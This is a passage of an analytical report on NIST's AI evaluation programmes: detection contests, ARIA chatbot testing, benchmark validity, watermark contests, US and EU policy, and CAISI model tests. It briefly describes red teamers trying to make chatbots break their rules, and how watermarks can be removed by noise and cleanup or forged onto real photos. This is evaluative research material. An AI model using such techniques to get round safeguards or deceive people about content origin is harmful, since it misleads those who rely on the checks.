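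The framework helps separate disagreements about the definition, such as whether a generator should aim for an AUC of 0.5 or something lower, from disagreements about the instruments, such as whether ten assessors are enough. A teacher or an intelligence analyst can contribute to the AUC question without knowing any statistics. The table also shows that the detectors in the pilot are part of the instrument for measuring generators. Teams changed the detectors between rounds, so the same summaries could get a different score each time.

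Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a measuring instrument. They point to two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping whose developers defined a stereotype only broadly, so the paid online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation counted as one. Wallach and colleagues also cite a finding that models' scores on some maths tests were related to how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

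The examples are well chosen, but they do not show how widespread the problem is. Wallach and colleagues also do not show that tests built with their framework are better. They answer colleagues' objection that current evaluations "kind of work" by saying that this is no longer enough now that people use AI in so many settings.

Some of the same researchers later tested benchmarks directly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight unsuitable benchmarks, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and should agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

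Many benchmarks did badly either at distinguishing different abilities or at agreeing with other tests of the same thing. Rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as closely as rankings on different reasoning tests matched each other. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often agreed only weakly.

Sharing a format predicted agreement between tests better than sharing a subject did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether a language model graded the test, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared.

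The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

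The findings also have a less damaging explanation. Strong models tend to be better at most things, so a knowledge test and a reasoning test could rank models alike and still measure different abilities. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of this general ability from their analysis. They also accept that safety tests may agree weakly because a word like "bias" covers so much. The BBQ result is harder to dismiss, because the example question shows how poor reasoning lowers the score.

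Summarisation was the only capability whose test rankings differed from the others. This is mildly encouraging for NIST's choice of task, though NIST published detection scores for its generators and no scores for the quality of their summaries.

### The case for a narrow task

Even if these criticisms are right, a narrow task makes differences in scores easier to explain. If every team gets the same articles, word limit and scoring rule, a difference must come from the systems or from chance. When users ask their own questions and judge the answers by their own standards, it could also come from the users. An organiser can also repeat a narrow task with next year's models and measure the change.

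A score justifies comparisons between systems on the task tested, but not broad claims about what they can do. If system A beat system B at a task, that is true whether or not the task resembles real use. A buyer who wants to know which system will do better at another task has to assume that the ranking carries over. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that it often does for the capabilities of language models, since the models ranked similarly across many kinds of test. Image detectors are less predictable. In the NTIRE contest, the team with the third-best AUC on unaltered images finished last of nine on altered ones.

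### ARIA, a broader design

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) gives up some of this comparability to learn how people get on with an application. For its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three scenarios. In NIST (2025), the instructions to red teamers explain that each scenario stands in for a wider risk:

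| Scenario | What the chatbot should avoid | Wider risk |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Giving away the plot of a series | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Ignoring a user's dietary needs | Harmful bias and other failures of personalisation |
| Pathfinder (travel planning) | Stating false travel information | Confident falsehoods |

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger and hot dog recipe for a vegetarian. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for example by getting them to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the chatbots for their own purposes until they had what they needed. Both groups then filled in questionnaires, and seven trained annotators labelled 508 dialogues.

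Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combines the results. Every answer and label becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. These form the bottom of a tree, and each level above summarises the one below, mostly by averaging. The score at the top is the highest of the three test results, so good results on two tests cannot hide a bad one on the third. With 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, the pilot produced these example scores:

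| Test | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Of the three systems, the travel planner and the TV chatbot looked safer with the fixed prompts than when people used them, and the meal planner looked much worse.

Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the meal planner scored as less risky in the field than in model testing, including that its users overlooked faults that the annotators noticed. This cannot be the main reason, because the annotators also labelled the field dialogues. They found less risk in the field on four of the five questions they answered for both tests, and the basic functionality score fell from 9.00 to 1.88. The fixed prompts used in model testing are a more likely cause. NIST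 sent lines such as "Actually, this is what I meant" regardless of the chatbot's previous answer, and a chatbot that treated each prompt separately could not have responded properly. The model-testing scores also come from very few dialogues.

Greenberg and colleagues found some problems in all three chatbots, including unnatural dialogue and superfluous information. The finding about superfluous information is doubtful. The chatbots scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on it in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Three different chatbots are unlikely to match so closely. The annotators made only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, so the scores may reflect how NIST processed sparse data more than how the chatbots behaved.

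Realistic dialogues are also hard to judge. In 111 of 741 cases, annotators could not decide whether a chatbot had broken a rule. In the text pilot, by contrast, a detector's answer was either right or wrong.

ARIA's pilot cannot rank the applications it tested. NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the method does not yet account for uncertainty. The pilot had seven applications and only three scenarios, so at least three applications must have shared a scenario. NIST could therefore compare systems in a later round if it recruited enough testers.

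NIST has since encouraged others to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for building a customised assessment. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Tests that fit an organisation's needs should help it make better decisions, but outsiders will find the results harder to compare.

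### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as a set of voluntary practices in three groups. Under the guidance, evaluators should define their objective before choosing a benchmark, set up and run the test carefully, and then analyse and report the results. NIST says that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective but are useful when time, money or expertise is short. It also asked for comments on when other kinds of evaluation work better. Princeton researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings on whether AI agents are reliable.

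According to a second publication, NIST's *New Report* from February 2026, evaluators often give one accuracy figure without saying whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions.

Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on similar questions, is probably between 72% and 88%, because another 100 questions might have suited it better or worse. A second model that always gets 76 right is certainly worse on this test, but it could be the better model on similar questions. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they mean and to calculate the uncertainty accordingly.

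It also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields. In its simplest form, the method estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and relates them to the probability p of a right answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, but a 27% chance with one of difficulty 2. The method treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which lets it estimate generalised accuracy. NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and got narrower margins of error than with simple averages. The method requires more assumptions, although evaluators can check some of them against the data.

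The estimates can also help show what a test measures. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, difficulty for AI models was only weakly related to the level the question writers had assigned. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged the level. In either case, a model that correctly answers a question labelled "expert" has not necessarily shown more ability than one that correctly answers an "undergraduate" question.

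Two models or tasks with the same average score can also behave differently. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task involved reading simple tables, and the other involved judging whether an argument was logically valid. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models switched between right and wrong answers more often on the logic task. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably help more with that task.

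Evaluators can measure such inconsistency only if they run each question more than once. Repeated runs would normally give the same text under the fixed settings in NIST's 2026 text challenge. NIST could follow its own statistical advice by also running each generator several times with the randomness switched on.

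## From evaluation results to information-integrity policy

A score can be good evidence about one detector but of little use to someone writing a rule on labels, court evidence or online fakes. Such rules are usually meant to help people get information they can trust, and knowing whether an AI made something is only part of that.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its volume on generative AI, defines information integrity broadly, to cover both information itself and the ways people create, exchange and consume it. High-integrity information is accurate, separates fact from opinion and inference, and makes clear what is uncertain and how far it has been checked. Readers can trace it to its original source. NIST took the definition from a 2022 White House research roadmap.

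Origin and accuracy are separate parts of information integrity. NIST cites a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly pushed down share prices. That picture was both AI-made and false, so a good detector would have helped. But a real photograph of a fire in another city, posted with the same caption, could have had the same effect, and even a perfect detector would not have flagged it. A detector would also flag an AI-written flood warning that was correct in every detail.

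The text pilot tested only whether a text was written by a person or an AI. Iyer and colleagues state that NIST's evaluations do not assess whether AI-generated content is factual, and that their study does not consider policy or regulation. The 2026 text challenge also tests whether a text is believable, but a believable text can still be false.

### The route planned in 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set out a route from research on synthetic content to federal practice. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.5 had four steps:

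1. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department, of which NIST is part, would report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, and on ways to test the software.
2. Within another 180 days, it would issue guidance on authentication and detection.
3. Within 180 days of that guidance, the White House budget office would tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish.
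4. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would consider amending them to reflect the guidance.

NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* describes the agency's part in the first step. Tabassi's (2024) slides, *AI Innovation Lab*, list the report and the guidance as separate items with their own deadlines. They also show that the US AI Safety Institute planned its own guidance on detecting synthetic content.

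In April 2024, NIST released four documents alongside GenAI, including a draft of the synthetic-content report. NIST finished the report in November 2024, two months before the pilot's last round closed and seven months before it published the results, so the guidance could not use the contest's measurements of how well detectors work.

The contest may still have influenced the report through shared staff. Of the six people who wrote the report (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), Yooyoung Lee led GenAI, and Peter Fontana and George Awad were on its team.

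NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) relies on other people's studies for its evidence on detectors. One from 2023 found that image detectors were right 61% to 70% of the time on pictures from generators they had not been trained on. The report adds that many researchers blame the lack of standard tests and data sets for the continuing dispute over text detectors. GenAI could have helped with this problem if it had started a year or two earlier.

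DiResta and Willner (2023), in *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, argued that the order put too much emphasis on technical solutions. NIST's own report partly supports them, citing a study of provenance information, which describes where content came from and how it has changed. When this information was incomplete or marked as falsified, people trusted even honest content less than when they saw no provenance information, so a technically correct label can make people doubt something true.

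A detector can support labelling a picture "AI-generated", which describes how it was made, but not "deceptive", which describes its possible effect on the viewer. NIST warns that people sometimes assume synthetic content is harmful and other content harmless, so they may infer more than the detector found even from the label "AI-generated".

### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it is now listed as defunct in the policy database AGORA (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Three days later, Order 14179 required agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order. Order 14179 remains a foundation of US policy, and a December 2025 order on national AI policy refers to it in its opening (Federal Register, 2025).

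The revocation cancelled the third and fourth steps before they were due, so the budget office no longer had to tell agencies how to label their content, and the purchasing council no longer had to consider new rules. NIST's report remained available as voluntary advice. GenAI continued, but there was no longer a set process for bringing its results into federal practice.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. It also told NIST to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its project on deepfakes, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording made or altered with AI, often of a real person.

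The first task could affect much of NIST's work on information integrity. In the framework's companion volume on generative AI, the section on this subject is largely about misinformation, which people spread without meaning to deceive, and disinformation, which they spread to deceive. If NIST applied the instruction to that volume, it would have to rewrite most of the section.

Together, the two tasks favour research on the origin of content over research on its accuracy. The government still wants to know whether a recording is fake, but it is less willing to have NIST discuss whether a claim is false. NIST's work still involves misleading content after the change, since prompter teams in its text challenge have to produce misleading texts.

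### What a rule-maker needs besides AUC

Suppose a government office receives 10,000 public comments on a proposed law, and 5% of them are AI-generated. The office uses a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%.

- Of the 500 AI-made comments, the detector flags 475.
- Of the 9,500 human comments, it flags 950.
- It flags 1,425 in all, and only 475 of these, or one third, are AI-made.

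If the office discarded every flagged comment, it would remove two comments written by people for every one generated by AI. The detector could still have an excellent AUC, about 0.98 if its scores for human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width.

The office could raise the threshold. On the same bell-curve assumption, the results would be:

| False positive rate | AI comments flagged (of 500) | Human comments flagged (of 9,500) | Share of flagged comments that are AI-made |
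|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 1% | 363 | 95 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 217 | about 10 | 96% |

All three rows are for the same detector, with the same AUC, and no contest result can determine which row the office should choose. If half the comments were AI-made, about 90% of the flags would be correct even at the lowest threshold.

NIST makes a similar point in the synthetic-content report. Some experts argue that AUC, accuracy and F1 miss the most important consideration because a false accusation can do so much damage. They prefer to fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and report how much AI content the detector catches at that rate. The text pilot's leaderboard showed this only for a false positive rate of 10%, the rate in the example above.

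A small contest cannot measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in the test, the organiser would need about 30,000 independent human texts, compared with the pilot's 180, to show with 95% confidence that the detector's true rate was below 0.01%.

An overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. NIST reports that detectors have flagged English text more often when the writer was not a native speaker. If 10% of the 9,500 human comments came from such writers, the detector could flag 40% of their comments and 6.7% of the rest and still have an overall rate of 10%. A rule-maker would therefore need separate rates for the groups that the rule affects, which the pilot's ten assessors could not have supplied.

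Finally, a rule-maker needs to know how well the detector works on new generators or altered content, and how quickly its results go out of date. A rule that named an approved detector would have to provide for retesting it.

### Deepfake evidence in court

The Action Plan singled out courts because fake evidence could lead to wrong verdicts. NIST researchers had already been working on the problem. In *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a set of slides for a forensics conference, Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) described growing pressure on legal and forensic systems.

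The project trains detectors on older deepfake methods and tests them on both older and newer ones, including on blurred or compressed images. This design suits courts because a forensic laboratory will often have to examine a fake from a generator that its software was not trained on. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a web page updated in August 2026, says that test data should also include "dirty" evidence such as low-quality surveillance footage.

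NIST plans to ask forensic examiners what tools and evidence they work with, and then write guidelines. It is also preparing a Deepfake Challenge Kit with sample media, scoring software and a technical framework. The kit is mainly for training examiners to build test sets that suit their own agency's cases. The results should be more relevant to those cases than a national contest's would be, but two laboratories with different test sets will not be able to compare their scores.

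The kit teaches examiners to calculate ROC curves and AUC. A judge will probably find the curve more useful, because federal judges may consider, among other factors, a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. The curve shows the error rates at whatever threshold the examiner uses, while AUC is not an error rate.

The Action Plan also asked the Justice Department to consider guidance based on proposed Rule of Evidence 901(c). Under the proposal, a party that challenges an item as an AI fake must first show that a jury could reasonably find it fake. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

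This test would be hard to apply to a detection score because the result depends on how common fakes are. With the detector from the earlier example, if 5% of exhibits were fake, a flagged exhibit would still have a two-in-three chance of being authentic, so it could pass. If half were fake, the chance would be only about one in ten. Parties presumably challenge suspicious exhibits more often, so fakes should be more common among challenged exhibits than among exhibits in general. But a detector's test results don't show what share of challenged exhibits are fake, so the judge would have to rely on other evidence in the case.

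NIST's related project, GenAI: Deepfakes 2026, starts with AI-generated faces of people who don't exist, then swaps faces or bodies, changes the context and alters the images to fool detectors. Face-verification software is used to check that the results are convincing. Using invented people avoids harming real ones, but NIST will also need genuine photographs to measure false alarms.

NIST justifies the project by saying that detection systems perform 45% to 50% worse in operational use than in academic tests. The figures match those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower on the videos, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would reduce a nearly perfect detector to roughly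 the level of guessing.

NIST's wording is too broad if its source is *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, whose figures apply to ready-made open-source detectors. Commercial detectors and detectors fine-tuned on the new data did better, though neither matched human forensic analysts. The comparison with analysts may be the most useful result for a court, since it suggests that software should assist an expert, not replace one.

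### Watermarks as an alternative

A detector infers an item's origin from its content. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator adds to the content. When the watermark works, the detector only has to check for that signal.

One method for text, which NIST describes in the synthetic-content report, changes how a language model picks its next token. Before each choice, a function uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, and the model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers do not notice the change, but anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens.

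Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a text has 200 tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, and a count of 140 or more would occur by chance in only about one unmarked text in 100 million. This false positive rate can be calculated from the method, provided the tokens behave roughly like independent coin tosses, whereas the organiser of a detection contest needs huge numbers of human texts to establish a rate that low.

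The advantage shrinks if someone rewrites the text. If paraphrasing reduced the count to 120 green tokens, about one unmarked text in 350 would have at least that many by chance. Some texts also have little room for a watermark. NIST points out that people and machines usually continue "1 + 1 =" the same way.

Images have more room for a hidden signal, but people can remove it. Researchers have proved that if a watermark changes an existing image only slightly, an attacker can reliably destroy it by adding noise and then cleaning up the picture with software. The proof does not cover watermarks that shape the whole image from the start, although attackers have removed some of those as well. Someone could also forge a watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

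Watermark designers also have to balance competing aims. Repeating the signal in many parts of an image makes it harder to erase, but leaves less room for other information, such as the name of the generator. A stronger signal survives more editing, but may spoil the image. If the designer publishes everything needed to detect the watermark, anyone can check for it, but a forger may learn how to copy it.

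The most important limit for policy is that a watermark works only if the generator's operator adds it, and a propagandist can choose a generator that does not use one. Suppose half of the 500 AI-made comments in the earlier example carry a watermark and the office finds them all without a false alarm. The remaining 9,750 comments still include 250 made by AI, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote something.

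Provenance can also be recorded in metadata, the information stored alongside a file's content. A digital signature lets the recipient check who supplied that information and whether anyone has changed it since. But websites often strip metadata from files, so NIST suggests combining it with a watermark that is harder to lose.

### The 2026 watermark contests

Three organisers announced contests for 2026 in which entrants must embed a watermark and recover it. NIST lists one for images, but as of October it had not published the evaluation plan or any results.

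JPEG Trust (2026), a project of the committee behind the JPEG image format, ran its contest from February to April. Each entrant's software had to hide 100 random bits in an image. The organisers scored how little this changed the image and how many bits were wrong after an attack. The attacks included noise, rotation, five kinds of compression and editing by generative AI.

If a checker accepts any image in which at least 80 of the 100 bits are right, random bits would pass less than once in a billion tries. A watermark can therefore have a bit error rate of 20% and still identify an image very reliably. But an unmarked image does not necessarily produce random bits, and the published rules describe robustness tests only on marked images. So a method could win without anyone knowing its false alarm rate.

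Teams first reported results on data they had been given, and the organisers planned to then test the best entries on unseen images. The organisers ranked entries separately for each class of attack, so good results against compression could not obscure a weakness against AI editing. They were due to announce the top three on 30 April 2026.

PAN ran a contest for text and has published the results. Entrants received political speeches and had to watermark them without changing the meaning. The organisers attacked the marked texts with varying severity and then ran each team's detector. The final score is:

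Score = max(BLEU, BERTScore) × balanced accuracy

BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the original, and BERTScore measures how closely the meaning does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

| Entry | Balanced accuracy | BLEU | BERTScore | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeyang (first) | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.992 | 0.818 |
| aimoment (second) | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.988 | 0.775 |
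| alex-csed-3n (sixth) | 0.819 | 0.071 | 0.887 | 0.727 |
| PAN's baseline | 0.720 | 0.014 | 0.880 | 0.633 |

The sixth-placed entry detected its watermark almost as well as the winner but changed the speeches much more. The baseline kept hardly any of the original wording (BLEU 0.014). It uses the green-list method, which watermarks text as a model generates it, so the baseline probably had to rewrite each speech to add the watermark.

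A system that returned every speech unchanged and guessed which ones were watermarked would score 0.5, because its similarity would be perfect and its balanced accuracy 0.5. The winner's 0.818 is well above that but still too low for the system to be used on its own. The leaderboard does not show how often it missed marked texts and how often it wrongly flagged unmarked ones, but if the two rates were equal, each would be 17.6%. At those rates, if 5% of texts carried the watermark, only about one flag in five would be right.

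PAN's task also differs from what a law on AI content would normally require. Its entrants added watermarks to existing speeches, while an AI company can build a watermark into text as its model generates it. This gives the company more freedom in designing the watermark, so the contest may understate what companies could achieve.

### The EU's marking duties

The European Union has gone further than the United States in turning these methods into legal duties. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-made text published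 to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

That exception is sensible because an editor who checks an article and takes responsibility for its contents gives readers a better assurance of accuracy than a label describing how the first draft was written.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its marking duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market, but not new ones, until February 2027 to comply.

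A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would provide free tools to check content and use several layers of marking, since no single technique was good enough. The Commission planned to finish the code by mid-2026.

Neither Article 50 nor that first draft requires a particular score in a shared test. The Act sets no maximum false positive rate and does not list the attacks a watermark must survive. A company whose watermark performed like PAN's winner could argue that this was the best technically feasible result for text, and a regulator would have no official pass mark to judge that claim against.

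Standardised tests could still become important, because Article 50 allows technical standards to serve as evidence of the state of the art. JPEG Trust is developing an international standard for watermarks in media, and its contest used criteria from that work. If regulators treated the standard as a measure of good practice, its tests would affect how companies comply. So far, the draft standard has influenced the contest, rather than the other way round.

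### Whether a contest result has shaped a rule

These documents contain no evidence that a GenAI score has shaped a rule in the United States or the EU. The 2023 order, the AI Act and NIST's synthetic-content report could not have used the pilot's results because they came out before them. The Action Plan, which appeared a month after the results, comes closest, but it recommends the Guardians of Forensic Evidence evaluation, and the White House was endorsing a plan for testing rather than relying on a test result.

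NIST has based a rule on a contest before, in cryptography. In 1997, it invited researchers to propose a new encryption method, and other experts spent years trying to break the entries. In 2001, it made the winner the Advanced Encryption Standard, which federal agencies then had to use for much of their sensitive data. The contest produced a public method that NIST could name in a rule and that has remained secure for decades.

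A ranking of AI detectors is harder to use in this way. NIST kept the pilot's teams anonymous, so an agency that wanted the best detector could not find out who made it. The ranking would also go out of date as new generators appeared. A watermark is more like an encryption method, because a standard can specify how to embed and detect it. NIST's image watermark challenge therefore has a better chance of leading to a rule than its detection contests, provided it tests unmarked images as well as marked ones.

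## How national AI safety bodies use challenge problems

When NIST launched GenAI in April 2024, it said the programme would "help inform the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute", a new government body for testing advanced AI. There is little sign that the contests did so, even in ways that would not affect rules, such as supplying test data or scoring methods. The institute's successor and its British counterpart mostly test named models themselves, using tasks that resemble challenge problems but have no entrants.

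### Two separate parts of NIST

GenAI belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the US AI Safety Institute was a separate unit. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST (NIST slides, 2025). CAISI's duties included working with the laboratory on voluntary standards, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows US innovation policy. Later slides also present GenAI and CAISI as separate AI programmes (NIST, 2026).

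GenAI does not appear in NIST's list of the center's news items and publications from 2024 to December 2026. Most of the items concern tests of particular models, guidance on evaluation and agreements with other organisations. Staff may have exchanged ideas informally, but the list contains no example of the center using a GenAI result.

The center's duties help to explain this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page under the center's newest name, assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Testing how well software can tell AI summaries from human ones is of little use for those evaluations. The center also has to look for malign foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems, and a contest on misleading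 text might help with that. But NIST admits only American models to its 2026 text challenge, which rules out the systems the center most wants to understand.

The center's newest name fits the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies had been slow to adopt the term. The center published most of its model tests under the name CAISI.

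### The consortium

The institute also had a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and gave it six task groups:

- Draft standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use
- Annotation tools for ARIA, NIST's programme of tests with human users
- Gaps and open questions in evaluation methods
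- Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models
- Templates for documenting data sets, models and tests
- Evaluation methods relevant to chemical and biological security

No group in the consortium is devoted to GenAI. The closest is the one on misinformation, which NIST runs with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so it treats misinformation mainly as a fault in the analysts' own tools. That may be why the consortium kept the subject after the White House told NIST to remove it from the AI risk framework. The summaries in GenAI's text pilot were also written for an imagined analyst, and they would suit the group as test material if NIST added a check for accuracy.

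NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026. Any organisation with relevant technical skills may apply, but NIST alone decides who joins research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Four days after NIST renamed the consortium, President Trump gave other agencies the main role in testing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

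The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a decision that rests with the NSA's director. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

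The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, understood this to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share them. The order does leave "such a determination" to the director, but that phrase more naturally refers to the threshold for covered models. On either reading, the public has no right to see the results.

The order does not stop CAISI from publishing unclassified tests. According to Gizmodo, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, separately told it to stop publishing them. CAISI was expected to go on testing internally. Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let it publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers,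 and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

The halt did not last long, at least for Chinese models. CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and has since published it. Later items on its list cover two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Some findings apparently remain unpublished. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, criticised CAISI for refusing to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Those findings would probably be more useful for information-integrity policy than anything CAISI has published about hacking.

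### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A month before the order, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Anyone can download the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on cloud computers without the developer's help. It used nine benchmarks in five subject areas, and had committed to the overall set in advance to avoid choosing tests by their results.

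| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
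| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three maths contests, averaged | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 98% |

CAISI combined the results using a formula that relates a model's ability to a question's difficulty, the simplest form of the method in NIST's statistical guidance. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

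CAISI concluded from these scores that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures showed it level with models only two months old. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because they come from different benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek did slightly better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and about as well in science. Most of the gap came from hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. CAISI gave the five subject areas equal weight, so hacking and abstract reasoning, with only one test each, could lower the overall score considerably.

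Contamination may explain part of the disagreement, since PortBench was never public and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It can't easily explain the poor hacking result, because CAISI took those tasks from a public training platform. DeepSeek may simply be weaker at long tasks that require tools.

CAISI also may not have elicited the model's best performance. It reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly, but GPQA is a question-and-answer test, so this did not check the agent setup. For the hacking and software tasks, CAISI put every model into the same general-purpose agent, with a limit of 500,000 or 1 million tokens (weighted by type). This made the comparison fair, but DeepSeek's engineers might have built a better agent for their own model, as teams in an open contest would have had good reason to do.

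CAISI's evaluation has most parts of a challenge problem, including common tasks, some hidden data and one scoring rule. The main difference is that CAISI chose the models and ran them itself, so DeepSeek could not opt out or submit 92 versions in the hope that one would score well by chance.

### Britain's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. A range tests whether a model can combine many steps into a whole attack, while most hacking benchmarks test one skill at a time. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

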